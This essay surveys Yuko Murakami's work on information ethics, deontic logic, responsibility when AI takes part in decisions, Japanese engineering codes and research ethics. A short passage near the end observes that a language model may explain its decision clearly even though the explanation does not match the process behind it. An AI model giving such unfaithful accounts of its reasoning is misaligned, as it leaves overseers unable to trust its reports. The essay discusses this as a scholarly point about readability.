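# Yuko Murakami on information ethics, engineering ethics and AI in Japan

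## Who is Yuko Murakami, and what has Murakami written?

Yuko Murakami (村上祐子) is a Japanese philosopher and logician who works on the ethics of information technology and of the people who build it. Murakami is a professor at Rikkyo University's Graduate School of Artificial Intelligence and Science, and writes and lectures mostly in Japanese. Murakami began in formal logic, then worked on textbooks for university students, and later turned to artificial intelligence and discrimination built into data. Most of the later work belongs to information ethics (情報倫理), the study of right conduct in making, handling and using information and information technology. Japanese universities also commonly use the label ELSI, which stands for the ethical, legal and social issues that a technology raises.

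### Career

Murakami studied the history and philosophy of science to master's level at the University of Tokyo and took a doctorate in philosophy at Indiana University as a Fulbright scholar. Murakami then worked at the National Institute of Informatics (NII), Tohoku University and Rikkyo University, according to Rikkyo's staff biographies, *略歴等* (2026). NII's *Murakami Yuko*, a page in the national database of research grants, places Murakami in Tohoku's graduate school of science from 2009 and its graduate school of arts and letters from 2013. Murakami moved to Rikkyo in 2018 and took up a post in its AI school a year later. A 2014 conference biography, University of Alberta's *Murakami*, lists specialities including deontic logic (the formal logic of obligation, permission and prohibition), the logic of questions, the philosophy of information and university admissions. At the time, Murakami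 sat on the board of the Japan Association for Philosophy of Science and edited for two other learned societies.

Another researcher whose name is written with the same characters works on related subjects. That person teaches at Hiroshima University's centre for information and media education and has a separate researcher number and NII page, also titled *Murakami Yuko*. The Hiroshima researcher wrote the papers from 2021 onwards on chatbots in information ethics teaching, first-year students' anxiety about AI and a group-learning tool called HiGPT.

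### Two kinds of ethics

In autumn 2023 Murakami lectured at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a large public research body. Early in the slides, titled *人工知能の倫理の現状* ("The present state of the ethics of artificial intelligence") (村上, 2023), Murakami draws a distinction that makes the rest of the work easier to place.

One side is the ethics of science and technology (科学技術の倫理). A new technology causes friction when it enters society, and someone has to deal with that friction before there is a law to settle it. For Murakami, this is the job of ethics, which involves describing the social problem and stating a norm. Legal scholars and practitioners then ask whether existing law covers the case and, where it does not, draft new law with the norm in view.

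Self-driving cars in Germany illustrate the sequence. If a car cannot avoid hitting someone, its makers could in principle program it to choose the victim by sex or ethnic group. Murakami's norm is that institutions should be designed so that nobody on the spot has to make such a choice. The legal result is a German ban on using personal attributes to make the decision. Murakami sees a ranking behind the ban: the legal order comes before the greatest collective benefit, and a state should not pass laws that people cannot keep. The slides attribute this ranking to the German Ethics Council, a statutory body of 26 philosophers, clergy, physicians and scientists that advises government and parliament. The slides give the norm and the ban but not the steps between them, so the case illustrates the definition without testing it.

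The other side is the ethics of scientists and engineers (科学技術者の倫理), the norms by which researchers and engineers govern their own conduct. It overlaps with business ethics and with the ethics of professions such as medicine, which society entrusts with work that laypeople cannot do or check. Its aim is a research community that can regulate itself. Murakami remarks that the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science's standard online course in research ethics covers most of this subject.

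In crowdsourcing, researchers pay many people over the internet to do small tasks that generate data. Murakami reports that a data science paper was rejected on human rights grounds because the pay for such tasks was so low that it amounted to exploitation. The research community imposed this sanction itself, through its control over what gets published. Murakami names neither the paper nor the venue, so it is hard to say how common such rejections are.

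The distinction works better for questions than for whole projects, since one project can raise both kinds of question. The Moral Machine, a website from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare. Murakami objects that it gathers training data based on personal attributes, which is a problem for society at large. Murakami also argues that the project needed ethics review before it began because the task puts a mental burden on participants, an objection that concerns the researchers' own conduct.

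The first half of the scheme has a weakness. Murakami's definition runs from problem to norm to statute, with no stage for the argument that continues once a statute exists. The lecture's own material on face recognition shows this argument continuing. San Francisco banned the technology on public surveillance cameras in May 2019. Portland and other American jurisdictions followed in 2020, and some of their bans also covered private businesses. Afterwards the trend turned back towards partial regulation.

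### Information ethics as a university subject

Information ethics covers both halves of the distinction, since it deals with what a society should allow and with how programmers and data scientists should behave. In Japan the subject seems to have grown more through study groups and textbooks than through any agreed curriculum. A research group of the Japan Society for Management Information published an early general book, Murata (村田, 2004), *情報倫理*, subtitled "individuals and organisations in the internet age". Murata (2016), *企業における情報倫理*, a paper on information ethics in companies, explained that the field is difficult because computing crosses borders and spreads faster than earlier waves of mechanisation did. People struggle to recognise the problems it causes, the law is often missing or does not fit, and sometimes there is no procedure for making a rule. Murakami's ethics of science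 and technology should fill a similar gap.

*「情報と倫理」から我々は何を学ぶべきか* ("What should we learn from 'Information and Ethics'?"), written no earlier than 2020, describes a general course that was optional, led to no qualification and had no established curriculum. The lecturer began with three recent textbooks but soon found them inadequate, as online pile-ons and fake news about the American presidential election made the syllabus out of date.

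The ELSI label had more institutional support. In *AIへの対応をめぐる中央大学の社会的責務*, Sato (佐藤, 2025) told a meeting of universities on ELSI that Chuo University had opened a data science centre in 2020 and an ELSI centre in 2021, and had issued a policy on generative AI in 2023. Sato, a law professor and vice-president at Chuo, had drafted the policy. Murakami used the term in the same period, including in the titles of at least five talks in 2021.

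### Logic and the two textbooks

Murakami's earliest work is in logic. Talks from 2009 and 2010 covered the methods of deontic logic and the state of the logic of action, which studies sentences saying that somebody brings something about. Combined, the two can express whose obligation something is, which matters for ethics. "The records ought to stay private" states an obligation without saying whose it is, whereas "The operator ought to see to it that the records stay private" names an agent (行為主体), someone who counts as the doer of an act and can be asked to answer for it. In a 2013 talk, Murakami proposed a logical description of the concept of privacy, and a short 2017 paper concerned the semantics of a many-layered logic of action. Rikkyo University still describes the logical behaviour of the concepts of agent and action as the centre of Murakami's research.

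Murakami also wrote about how to teach logic. The abstract of a 2010 proposal to the Philosophy of Science Society Japan, which PhilPeople's *Yuko Murakami* reproduces, promises an outline curriculum that philosophers could share and a list of the logical skills that each branch of philosophy needs. (The same profile includes a 2004 physics paper on electron holography, almost certainly by a different Murakami.)

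The first of the two textbooks, *情報倫理入門* ("Introduction to Information Ethics"), appeared in 2012 and has 238 pages. Takushi Otani, a historian and ethicist of information technology who has worked with Murakami on several grants, edited it under the supervision of the philosopher Syun Tsuchiya. Murakami is one of ten authors, including Otani. The book is presumably the information ethics textbook for general university courses mentioned in the keywords of Murakami and Otani's shared grants. NII's entries include no table of contents and don't show who wrote which chapter, so no view in the book can be attributed to Murakami without checking the chapter credits.

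Much more is on record about the second, *科学技術をよく考える* by Iseda (伊勢田), Todayama (戸田山) and colleagues (2013), whose title means roughly "Thinking carefully about science and technology". It is a workbook in critical thinking, and Murakami is one of its four editors. The ten themes are:

- genetically modified crops
- practical uses of brain science
- smoking
- breast cancer screening
- the popular belief that blood type shapes personality
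- global warming
- earthquake prediction
- public spending on space science
- animal experiments
- whether it is legitimate even to debate the rights and wrongs of the atomic bombings

None of them is about computing.

The book came out of a research project that ran from 2009 to 2011 under Tetsuji Iseda, a philosopher of science at Kyoto University. NII's *Research and development of educational method in critical thinking* lists Murakami as a co-investigator. The project set out to combine teaching about science in society with teaching in critical thinking. Iseda (2011), in *科学技術社会論とクリティカルシンキング教育の実り多い融合は可能か*, explained why the two are hard to combine. Scholars who study science in society criticize the "deficit model", in which experts talk and the public's only problem is that it knows too little. Critical thinking courses mostly follow that model, since the teacher has the skill and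 the students lack it.

The project's summary on NII's database proposes that students learn to use each model of communication where it fits, and describes a teaching format that starts from opposing viewpoints. Iseda's final report, *科学技術社会論と融合したクリティカルシンキングの研究および教育手法開発*, makes the bolder claim that the material was new in asking students to consider whether critical thinking is itself desirable. The theme on the atomic bombings seems to apply this idea, since its question is whether the argument should take place at all.

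The workbook was still in use in autumn 2025, when a Kyoto University course for graduate students from across the university assigned it alongside a newer book on space development (*科学技術と社会に関わるクリティカルシンキング*, 2025). The class chooses six of the fourteen themes in the two books and spends about two sessions on each. Iseda, one of the workbook's editors, teaches the course, so it is weak evidence that people other than the editors use the workbook.

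### AI from 2015, data from 2021

Artificial intelligence became a main subject of Murakami's work with a 4.81 million yen grant that Murakami led from April 2015 to March 2018. The co-investigator was Takeo Tatsumi, a specialist in computing education at the Open University of Japan. The grant's closing summary, NII's *Singularity and logic of responsibility*, criticizes "the singularity argument", by which it means the claim that AI will annihilate humanity, as immature and short of evidence. The argument was spreading fast when the project began. The summary adds that the notions of personality, humanity and responsibility need revision regardless of that claim, and that the work on the logic was still unfinished. It is a self-report of a few sentences by the grant holders, dates from about 2018, and doesn't give the reasoning behind their judgment.

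Around the time of the grant, Murakami gave talks on automated moral reasoning (2015), on "strong" and "weak" singularity (2016) and on whether AI can solve the trolley problem (2016), the philosophers' puzzle about diverting a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of several. In the same period, Murakami wrote a paper on agents (2016), papers on schooling co-written with Tatsumi and Otani, and surveys of AI ethics and its guidelines (2018 and 2019).

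From 2021 the titles shift to data. Murakami spoke on the ELSI of data science in 2021 and on data science and discrimination in 2022. That year Murakami also gave two talks whose titles adapt Hannah Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil" to the digital world, one of them at a symposium on whether an engineering society should revise its code of ethics. The database lists only titles, hosts and dates for these talks, so it doesn't show what Murakami concluded. The AIST slides are the best guide to the content. They use the term "discrimination by data" for unequal treatment that results from how data fields are chosen, how data is collected or how a system is run.

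### How much there is to read

NII's page lists 187 products for Murakami, but that count includes duplicates and other people's work. The database lists a work once for each grant that supported it, so the article "Philosophy and Higher Education in Japan" (2017) appears four times. It also includes works by other members of the same projects. Several entries, including a translated handbook of instructional design, are by Masayuki Murakami (村上正行), an educational technology researcher who shared a grant with Yuko Murakami. The list for the singularity grant has seven books, five of them by Tatsumi and other co-authors. The other two are a translation of the second volume of Andrew Hodges's biography of Alan Turing, with no translator named, and a chapter in a handbook of contemporary philosophy, with no author named.

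The rest are mostly conference talks. The database marks a few articles as open access, including the 2018 and 2019 surveys and a 2017 paper on information education for a life with robots. These articles and the AIST slides are far more informative than the long list of titles.

The two newest entries, both from 2023, are a talk on the security and ethics of operating machines and bodies at a distance, and *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy*, a collection of journal papers with Murakami among its eight authors. The database lists grants but no publications or talks for 2024 to 2026. Murakami takes part in three projects under other leaders: Otani's on an information ethics that encourages liberty and tolerance (2024 to 2026), one on technologies with both civilian and military uses (2025 to 2027), and one on AI that monitors pupils' activity in class (2025 to 2028). The gap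 may be due to incomplete reporting, since the database collects what researchers report under their grants and is also missing the 2023 AIST lecture.

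## Who is responsible when an AI system takes part in a decision?

In *Symbiosis of AI and Human*, a two-page 2016 paper for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, Murakami used a game of Go to illustrate how people ordinarily assign responsibility. A program picks the moves and a person puts the stones on the board. People blame the person for putting a stone in the wrong place, but not for a terrible move picked by the program. Murakami takes this to show that people already follow an unstated rule that each act has its own agent, who answers for it.

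The example doesn't settle who is responsible for the terrible move. That hardly matters in Go, but it would matter a great deal if the program were choosing a drug dose.

### When the agent can be copied

Murakami thinks AI undermines the Go rule's assumption that each act has one physical agent behind it. A robot arm placed the pieces in a series of matches between professionals and programs, and several arms could repeat the same movement at once. AI agents can also pool their learning. People are imperfect at passing on what they have learned, whereas Google was developing systems that merge what many agents learn in parallel.

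Suppose a hundred cars run the same driving program, and one brakes too late and crashes. A dirty sensor would be a fault in that car alone. If the program misjudges wet roads, all hundred cars share the fault, and it is partly luck that this one crashed. If the misjudgment came from data pooled across the fleet, no single car learned it on its own. Murakami asks where one agent ends and the next begins in such cases, and whether it is acceptable to repair the system and simply keep using it.

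Murakami also asks who is responsible when a person makes a mistake with an AI's help. The possible answers are the person, the person and the AI jointly, or the AI together with its developers. Murakami does not choose one, and turns to what makes something an agent.

### Agreement instead of consciousness

One answer is that an agent must be conscious. People who lose consciousness can't exercise judgment, so we don't hold them responsible for what happens while they are unconscious. By the same reasoning, an unconscious machine is never an agent, and the human side is always responsible.

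Murakami rejects this and makes two claims. The bolder one is that consciousness is a social construction, so a machine is conscious in the same sense as humans once people share a name for it and single it out as an agent. The more modest one is that society decides who counts as an agent, so if it gave an AI legal personality, nobody would need to settle whether the AI was conscious. The modest claim is enough for a theory of responsibility, and company law makes it plausible, since courts fine companies even though companies have no feelings.

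Murakami's legal evidence is weaker. The paper mentions Google's self-driving car as if it had received legal personality. This probably refers to a February 2016 letter in which the American road safety regulator agreed to treat Google's software as the "driver" when interpreting vehicle safety standards. The letter didn't make the software a legal person or transfer liability to it. NII's final report on the grant that supported this work, "Singularity and logic of responsibility", also describes German and EU proposals on "e-personality" as vindicating the project. The European Parliament suggested a status of electronic person for advanced robots in 2017, but said in 2020 that AI systems have no legal personality. Murakami could reply that this refusal was also a social decision.

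### Common knowledge and human readability

For Murakami, it isn't enough that the parties communicate with one another. The rest of the community must also recognise that they do. This is the difference between mutual and common knowledge. A fact *p* is mutual knowledge in a group if everyone knows it (write this E*p*). It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end:

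C*p* = E*p* ∧ EE*p* ∧ EEE*p* ∧ …

If every nurse on a ward privately reads a memo saying that a program now sets the drip rates, they all know about the change, but each may think the others still expect a nurse to check. The head nurse can announce the change with everyone present, so that the nurses can hold one another to it.

Murakami concludes that a society living with AI needs human readability (人間可読性), meaning that machines' processes and output must appear in a form people can understand and discuss. This conclusion needs more argument, because the nurses could have common knowledge that the program sets the rates and still not understand any of its decisions.

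The paper later gives a better argument for readability. Machine learning sometimes produces results that nobody anticipated, so no agreement covers them. People then have to make a new judgment, which requires understanding those results. On this argument, readability matters mainly because it helps people revise an agreement.

### What the deontic logic contributes

The paper sorts moral machines into four levels:

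1. People can judge the machine's results morally.
2. The machine contains moral judgments as stored data.
3. The machine reasons about morality itself.
4. The machine has human-like reasoning and can bear responsibility.

Murakami credits the scale to "Moore 2010", which is missing from the reference list. The scale closely resembles a classification that the philosopher James Moor published in 2006. According to Murakami, researchers in 2016 were still developing level 3 and had little prospect of reaching level 4.

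Murakami's early work helped with level 3. Standard deontic logic treats a duty as whatever holds in all morally ideal worlds. This leads to Ross's paradox, in which a duty to post a letter implies a duty to post it or burn it. The philosopher John Horty proposed an alternative that starts from agents' choices. An agent's options divide the possible worlds into groups, and each world has a value. Option K dominates option K′ if, for every combination S of other agents' choices, every world in K ∩ S is worth at least as much as every world in K′ ∩ S, and the reverse isn't true. Roughly, an agent's duty is whatever its undominated options guarantee.

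Murakami (2007), in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic and a Sequel*, illustrates the use of such a logic with two hospital robots. Robot 1 looks after a patient on life support who should gradually recover. Robot 2 looks after a patient in extreme pain who needs an expensive drug. The designers rank the outcomes:

| | Robot 2 gives the drug | Robot 2 withholds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 continues life support** | best | bad |
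| **Robot 1 ends life support** | strongly negative | worst |

Continuing life support is better for Robot 1 whatever Robot 2 does, and giving the drug is better for Robot 2 whatever Robot 1 does. Each robot therefore has a duty that doesn't depend on predicting what the other will do.

The example comes from a team at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, later a partner in Murakami's grant. The team used a theorem prover to check which ethical code would guarantee the best outcome. A harsh utilitarian code failed. A common-sense code failed when it covered only Robot 2 but succeeded when it covered both robots. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed a general policy that robots should do only what a prover can show to be permissible in a deontic logic that humans have chosen.

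In 2005 Murakami published a complete set of axioms for a simplified version of Horty's logic, with a proof that a mechanical procedure can always decide whether a formula is valid. In this language "ought" applies only to something an agent does, so every duty belongs to an agent. Murakami (2004) acknowledges in *Utilitarian Deontic Logic* that the simplification brings back the paradoxes of standard deontic logic. In the 2007 slides Murakami suggests a stricter operator, which requires an agent's choice to match the command exactly.

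The proof also assumes that agents are independent, so any combination of their choices is possible. Copied systems break this assumption because two copies of a deterministic program with the same input will make the same choice, so some combinations can never occur. The logic works well for expressing whose duty something is, but only once somebody has distinguished the agents from one another.

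### Who decides what the problem is?

The hospital example is easy for a machine because people have already listed and ranked the outcomes. Murakami's other scale sorts value problems by how much of this work remains. The hospital drug can illustrate all four levels:

| Level | What the system must do | The hospital drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the best option by a given standard | Pick the best cell in the table above |
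| 2 | Put values on given possibilities | Weigh hours of pain against the drug's price |
| 3 | Decide which possibilities count | Decide whether to consider next month's patients |
| 4 | Decide what the problem is | Ask whether the issue is who gets the drug or why there is so little of it |

Machines are good at level 1. Murakami says that level 2 already has axioms and working systems, provided that people supply the range of possibilities and the estimates. Real problems are mostly at levels 3 and 4. Often nobody knows the probabilities, and for very rare events, finding them by experiment would cost too much. Such questions belong to trans-science, which means that they can be stated in scientific terms but science alone can't settle them, so people rely on agreement.

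Murakami wants procedures for agreement, including law, built into every stage from design to operation. A fully autonomous moral system would be as unwelcome as a selfish person who refuses to communicate. But Murakami accepts that AI could help people agree by estimating risks that could not be estimated before.

### Building an agent out of choices

Murakami returned to the boundaries of agents in "Reconstructing Agency from Choice", finished in spring 2020 and published in Morioka (2023), *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Philosophy*. The paper takes the "extended mind", the idea that a notebook can be part of someone's memory, and applies it to action. Its examples include trained musicians, who play as though the instrument were part of their body, and passengers, who make journeys with a railway they neither own nor control.

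In an earlier account, the philosopher Nakayama built extended agents from basic "atomic" agents and their tools. Murakami denies that there must be atomic agents at the base, because the parts may depend on one another in a circle. For instance, a driver relies on a navigation app, which relies on data from drivers.

The formal model has four steps:

- Moments form a tree ⟨T, <⟩, with a single past behind each moment and possibly many futures ahead.
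- A history *h* is one complete path through the tree.
- A choice at a moment *m* is a partition of the pairs ⟨*m*, *h*⟩, for the histories that pass through *m*. It groups the possible futures into options.
- An agent is a series of choices along one history.

Murakami takes choices as given and defines the agent from them, whereas earlier logics of action assigned choices to agents already given. On Murakami's definition, if a person could split in two, the result would be two agents with the same initial series of choices, and the same description fits a copied AI system.

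The definition makes regret puzzling. If I regret not leaving earlier, the person who left earlier is on another history and is therefore a different agent. Murakami answers that we identify people in two ways. One follows causes, and the other belongs to the "world of reason", where people justify what they did and consider what they could have done. In the world of reason, the community has to share the decision about which agents count as the same person.

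Any series of choices along a history satisfies the definition, including one that combines a surgeon's choices in the morning with a taxi driver's in the afternoon. Only the community's agreement excludes such cases, so the formal model depends on the 2016 view and can't replace it. The introduction also announces a test of identity called bisimulation, which treats two systems as the same if each can match the other's every step. By that test, two copies would seem to be one agent until they behaved differently. The formal section doesn't develop the test or define obligation or blame. NII's publication list includes a 2019 talk called "Moral Evaluation over an Extended Notion of Agency", but gives only the title.

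### The trolley problem and the German rules

In AIST slides from 2023, Murakami uses the trolley problem to argue for the norm behind Germany's rules on self-driving cars, which is that institutions should spare people at the scene from having to make impossible choices. The same norm covers the rationing of heart-lung machines. Murakami objects to saying that the trolley problem is "hard for AI", because this belittles the issue. Murakami thinks philosophers devised the problem to show what goes wrong when we maximise a single quantity, and that its point is that one can't choose. Murakami warns of a "new totalitarianism" if AI pursues the greatest total benefit at the expense of individual rights.

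Philippa Foot, who introduced the runaway tram in 1967, thought that the driver should obviously steer towards the one person. She wanted to explain why a judge, by contrast, may not have one innocent person executed to stop a riot that would kill five. Counting deaths gives the same answer in both cases, but most people think the cases differ. This supports Murakami's criticism of maximising, but not the claim that the tram driver can't choose.

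The slides present double effect as a compromise that relieves the person on the spot of responsibility for foreseen side effects, so that they answer only for intended consequences. The standard doctrine is much stricter, because a foreseen harm still needs a justification. The act must be permissible in itself, the agent must not intend the harm, the harm must not be the means to the good result, and the good must be serious enough to justify the harm.

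The difference matters for engineers, who can often foresee harm they don't intend. The slides' version also conflicts with an example in "Reconstructing Agency from Choice", where an authority knows that a drug may be harmful and fails to withdraw its approval. The authority doesn't intend the harm, but Murakami treats the inaction as an act of the organisation. People also may not apply the doctrine to machines as they do to humans. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* reports an experiment by Malle and colleagues in which observers judged such cases differently when the central actor was a robot.

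Murakami's German example is mostly right. In 2017 an ethics commission under the transport ministry, a separate body from the German Ethics Council, rejected any choice between victims based on age, sex, or physical or mental condition. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires accident-avoidance systems to put human life first and, if lives are at risk either way, not to weigh them by personal characteristics. EU approval rules for automated vehicles included a similar ban in 2022.

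The slides go too far in extending the ban to the use of data in general. EU data protection law restricts the processing of ethnicity and some other sensitive data, but it allows exceptions such as explicit consent, and it doesn't class sex as sensitive data. The German commission also accepted that programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

Someone still has to decide where the car goes, but the rules move that decision from a driver who has half a second to legislators and engineers who have years. That seems like an improvement, though it makes the engineers responsible for more.

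### Could a firm blame its own system?

If society decides who counts as an agent, a firm might try to have its software named as the agent to avoid responsibility. In Japan, the project *Consideration and suggestion on the concept of "responsibility"*, funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency, began in November 2016 and examined whether to blame developers, users, the AI or nobody. In practice, firms have answered for their systems. Kureha (2022), in *ロボットは謝るべきか?* ("Should robots apologise?"), notes that Microsoft apologised when its chatbot Tay produced hate speech in 2016.

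The best reply Murakami could give, drawn from the Go example, is that responsibility attaches to each act separately. Even if everyone agreed that a lending system is the agent that refuses loans, the firm would still be the agent that built the system, released it and kept it running. A firm also can't create common knowledge by putting a clause nobody reads in its terms of service. And if an agent can be a network of people and machines, the firm has no good reason to count only the software as the agent.

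German traffic law works much like this. It requires a human technical supervisor for each autonomous vehicle and keeps the owner liable for damage. But Murakami's theory doesn't guarantee such an outcome, and a powerful industry could lobby for a worse agreement.

*ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論* (Inohara 2022), a survey of the debate on robots' moral status, describes Kenneth Himma's argument that only conscious beings can be responsible. Himma reasons that responsibility requires that punishment be possible, and that punishment is meant to cause unpleasant mental states. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoid this problem by arguing that a system can be accountable, in that we can identify it as the source of a harm, without being a proper target of blame. Murakami doesn't draw this distinction but would benefit from it, because we could then name the lending system as the source of a bad refusal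 and still hold the firm responsible.

A deeper worry is whether people create responsibility by agreeing on it or only recognize responsibility that already exists. Hilary Putnam argued in 1964 that whether a robot is conscious calls for a decision and not a discovery. The Japanese philosopher Masayoshi Shibata likewise treats robots' membership of the moral community as a choice about how to live. Inohara doubts that such approaches can show which choices are right. If one group treats robots as partners and another treats them as tools, current practice can't settle which group is right. Agreement can also be mistaken, as it was when societies agreed that slaves weren't persons.

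I think agreement creates some kinds of responsibility and not others. It can settle who pays compensation or who must keep records, but it can't make it acceptable to leave a victim with nobody to turn to. Murakami's later work suggests the same, since the lecture rules out overriding individual rights for collective benefit and the paper on choice ties personhood to giving reasons. But Murakami never says outright that an agreement about agents can be mistaken.

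### From logic to language models

Machine moral reasoning has since taken a different route from the one Murakami described in 2016. Bringsjord and colleagues wanted to translate ethical codes into logic partly because machines couldn't work directly from natural language, a limitation they expected to last for the foreseeable future. In 2026 developers write rules of conduct in ordinary prose and train language models to follow them. An AI agent asked to cut a hospital's drug costs can decide what to investigate, propose options and question whether cost is the real problem. These tasks are at levels 3 and 4 of Murakami's scale of value problems, though doing them doesn't show that the system can bear responsibility.

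The new systems lack the proofs that the logicians wanted. Developers now rely mainly on tests, although Bringsjord and colleagues warned that a system can pass every test and still fail on the next case. Murakami asked for both process and output to be readable. This is now harder to judge, because a language model can explain its decision clearly even when the process behind the decision is unreadable, and the explanation may not match that process.

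The worry about copies is the most relevant today, because companies now run many instances of one model at the same time, each with its own instructions and tools. When one instance causes harm, investigators have to find out whether the fault lies in that instance's circumstances or in the model they all share.

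## What do information technologists owe the people their systems affect?

### Professional codes

In the 2023 AIST lecture, Murakami compares information technologists with doctors. Doctors have refined their rules since the Hippocratic Oath, and those who break them face expulsion from the medical association and sometimes the loss of their licence. Murakami thinks informatics affects society enormously but its professional ethics are incomplete, and concludes that the field needs legislation soon.

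In Japan, the code and the licence are less closely connected than this suggests. Membership of the Japan Medical Association is voluntary, and a doctor it expels can keep treating patients. Only the health minister can revoke a licence, after consulting a state council on medical ethics, and most cases follow a criminal conviction. Revocation works as a penalty because only licence holders may legally practise medicine. This supports Murakami's call for legislation, since a better code alone wouldn't subject information technologists to the same discipline.

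Japan already registers some technologists. A Professional Engineer (技術士) can qualify in information engineering, and information security specialists have a separate national register. Both groups have legal duties, including confidentiality, and the government can cancel their registration. But the law protects only the title, so someone who loses it can keep doing the same work. Restricting the work itself to licence holders would require defining that work, which is hard when anyone can write software. It would be easier to license particular roles, such as the person who approves a system for use in a hospital. Murakami doesn't say what the legislation should contain.

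The earlier surveys don't fill this gap. According to its abstract, Murakami's *Trends in Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) summarises the guidelines and ethical issues of AI research communities and lists some background theories. The abstract includes no assessment of whether guidelines work. The other survey, "Social Concerns on AI Ethics", appeared in March 2019 in *Artificial Intelligence*, the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (JSAI), as part of a special issue on automating moral judgment.

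*Digital banality of the evil* (Murakami, 2022) applied Arendt's phrase "the banality of evil" to bias and discrimination. Arendt had used it for the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, whom she thought thoughtless rather than monstrous. In the AIST slides, which contain the closest argument on record, Murakami writes that ending discrimination in data may require changes to social institutions, but that technologists should still be aware of their own part in it.

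### What the Japanese codes require

The Information Processing Society of Japan (IPSJ) adopted its code in 1996 and revised it in June 2022. According to IPSJ's comparison of the two versions, the old code asked members to consider cultural diversity but didn't mention discrimination. Members now promise not to discriminate by gender, sexual orientation, gender identity, disability, age, national origin, race or religion. Leaders of organisations had already promised to respect the dignity of everyone their systems affect, and now also promise not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation.

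The code contains no penalties, and members must decide which clause to follow when two conflict. Suppose an engineer finds that a client's hospital software underestimates the risk to some patients. One clause requires the engineer to keep the client's information confidential, and another requires the engineer to disclose dangers promptly. The promise not to retaliate binds members of the society, but the engineer's employer may not be a member. In 2025 Japan added criminal penalties for some retaliation to its whistleblower law, but the law protects reports of specified legal breaches, so a report that someone broke only the code wouldn't qualify.

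According to Otani's *The Institute of Electronics, Information and Communication Engineers (IEICE) and its Code of Ethics* (2023), IEICE is the largest Japanese society in its field. It published a revised code in September 2023 and then began a casebook with IPSJ, according to Soichiro Morishita's slides on the casebook. Two of the cases were online as videos when Morishita wrote the slides. Cases like these could help the engineer with the hospital software more than another general clause would.

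In a June 2023 statement on generative AI, IEICE (2023) opposed an unthinking halt to research and asked researchers to check training data for legal and ethical problems. It left the use of trained models to "social and policy discussions", but offered technical help with the problems that arise. This view of the engineer's job is narrower than that of IPSJ, which requires its members to consider the risks their technology poses to users and society.

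JSAI's February 2017 guidelines have nine articles and focus on researchers' conduct, as Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo explained in JSAI's report of a 2017 public debate. The ninth article is unusual because it extends the guidelines to AI itself. This fits Murakami's view that society could agree to treat a machine as an agent, but it doesn't help with enforcement, since a learned society can't discipline software.

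For now the societies rely mostly on training. The minutes of an engineering ethics council, JFES's *第118回技術倫理協議会 議事録* (2023), record that Japan's research integrity association was about to release a teaching unit on AI ethics and governance.

### Research on people

Controls on research are stronger than the codes, because ethics boards can stop a study and journals can refuse to publish it. Murakami thinks the Moral Machine, an MIT website where people chose whom a driverless car should spare, should have faced more of these controls. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) reports that the site gathered about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

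Murakami's complaint about gathering training data based on personal attributes is well founded. In 2018 a team that included some of the site's creators used the answers of 1.3 million people to train a model that predicts how voters would settle such dilemmas. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* presents this as a way to automate ethical decisions.

The complaint about ethics review is weaker, because Awad and colleagues report that MIT's review board approved the study. Murakami could still argue that the board asked too little, though the slides contain no evidence that the task distressed participants.

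Murakami also objects that the task is meaningless because the site asks people to make an impossible choice. But millions of people did choose, and a survey can show what they prefer without making those preferences into rules. Awad and colleagues themselves noted that the public's wish to spare the young conflicts with the German ban on distinguishing victims by age.

The lecture then turns to vulnerable subjects. Murakami quotes a definition, apparently from Japanese guidance on medical research, that covers people at an economic or medical disadvantage. Examples include people with limited judgment and people whose hopes of benefit, or fears about refusing, may unduly influence their decision to take part. Researchers must consider whether they need to recruit such people.

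Some crowd workers seem to fit this definition, since a person who depends on tiny payments may be unable to turn down an unpleasant task. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara and colleagues (2018) estimated a median wage of about two dollars an hour. That estimate makes it easier to believe Murakami's report of a paper rejected for exploitative pay. Ethics boards sometimes worry that generous payment tempts people to accept risks, but that worry is a poor reason to underpay someone for labelling pictures.

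A study can also harm people who took no part in it. Murakami cites 2022 guidance for editors at Springer Nature, who ask authors to consider the harm that any study about human groups might cause. For example, someone might use its conclusions to justify denying a group rights because of its social characteristics. The guidance matters for data science, which often reuses old records and so has no participants to protect. However, editors could reject sound but unwelcome findings based on a guess about misuse.

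Medicine provides the best numbers. CONSORT-AI is a 2020 checklist of what researchers should report about a clinical trial of an AI system. Murakami says most trials of machine learning didn't comply with it, citing a review by Plana and colleagues (2022), *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care*. The result was worse than that:

| Finding | Trials (of 41) |
|---|---|
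| Met every CONSORT-AI standard | 0 |
| Did not assess poor-quality or missing input data | 38 |
| Did not analyse the system's errors | 38 |
| Did not state whether the code was available | 37 |
| Reported participants' race or ethnicity | 11 |

Some of these trials predate the checklist, and poor reporting doesn't prove that a trial mistreated anyone. But without an analysis of errors, a doctor can't tell which patients the system is likely to fail.

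Military research raises the question of whether engineers are also responsible for uses they didn't intend. Murakami spoke at a 2019 IEICE session on military research, and the talk's title asks whether "autonomous intelligent machines versus humans" is the right framework for dual-use technology (technology with both civilian and military uses). NII gives the question without an answer. Murakami's current project on dual-use technology, led by Hirotsugu Oba, includes public opinion. In 2017, the Science Council of Japan urged universities to review research that might be used for military purposes, but IPSJ's code doesn't mention military work.

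### Privacy at home and in the street

Murakami's 2013 talk on a logical description of privacy belonged to a project led by Otani on how the meaning of privacy varies with context. Only the title of the talk is on record, but a simple formula shows what such a logic has to handle. Write K*c* *p* for "*c* knows *p*" and O for "it ought to be that". A duty of privacy might then be:

O ¬(*a* brings it about that K*c* *p*)

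If *a* is a clinic and *p* a diagnosis, the duty holds when *c* is the patient's employer but not when *c* is the surgeon. The formula also doesn't cover inference. A shop may work out the diagnosis from three harmless purchases, although nobody disclosed it.

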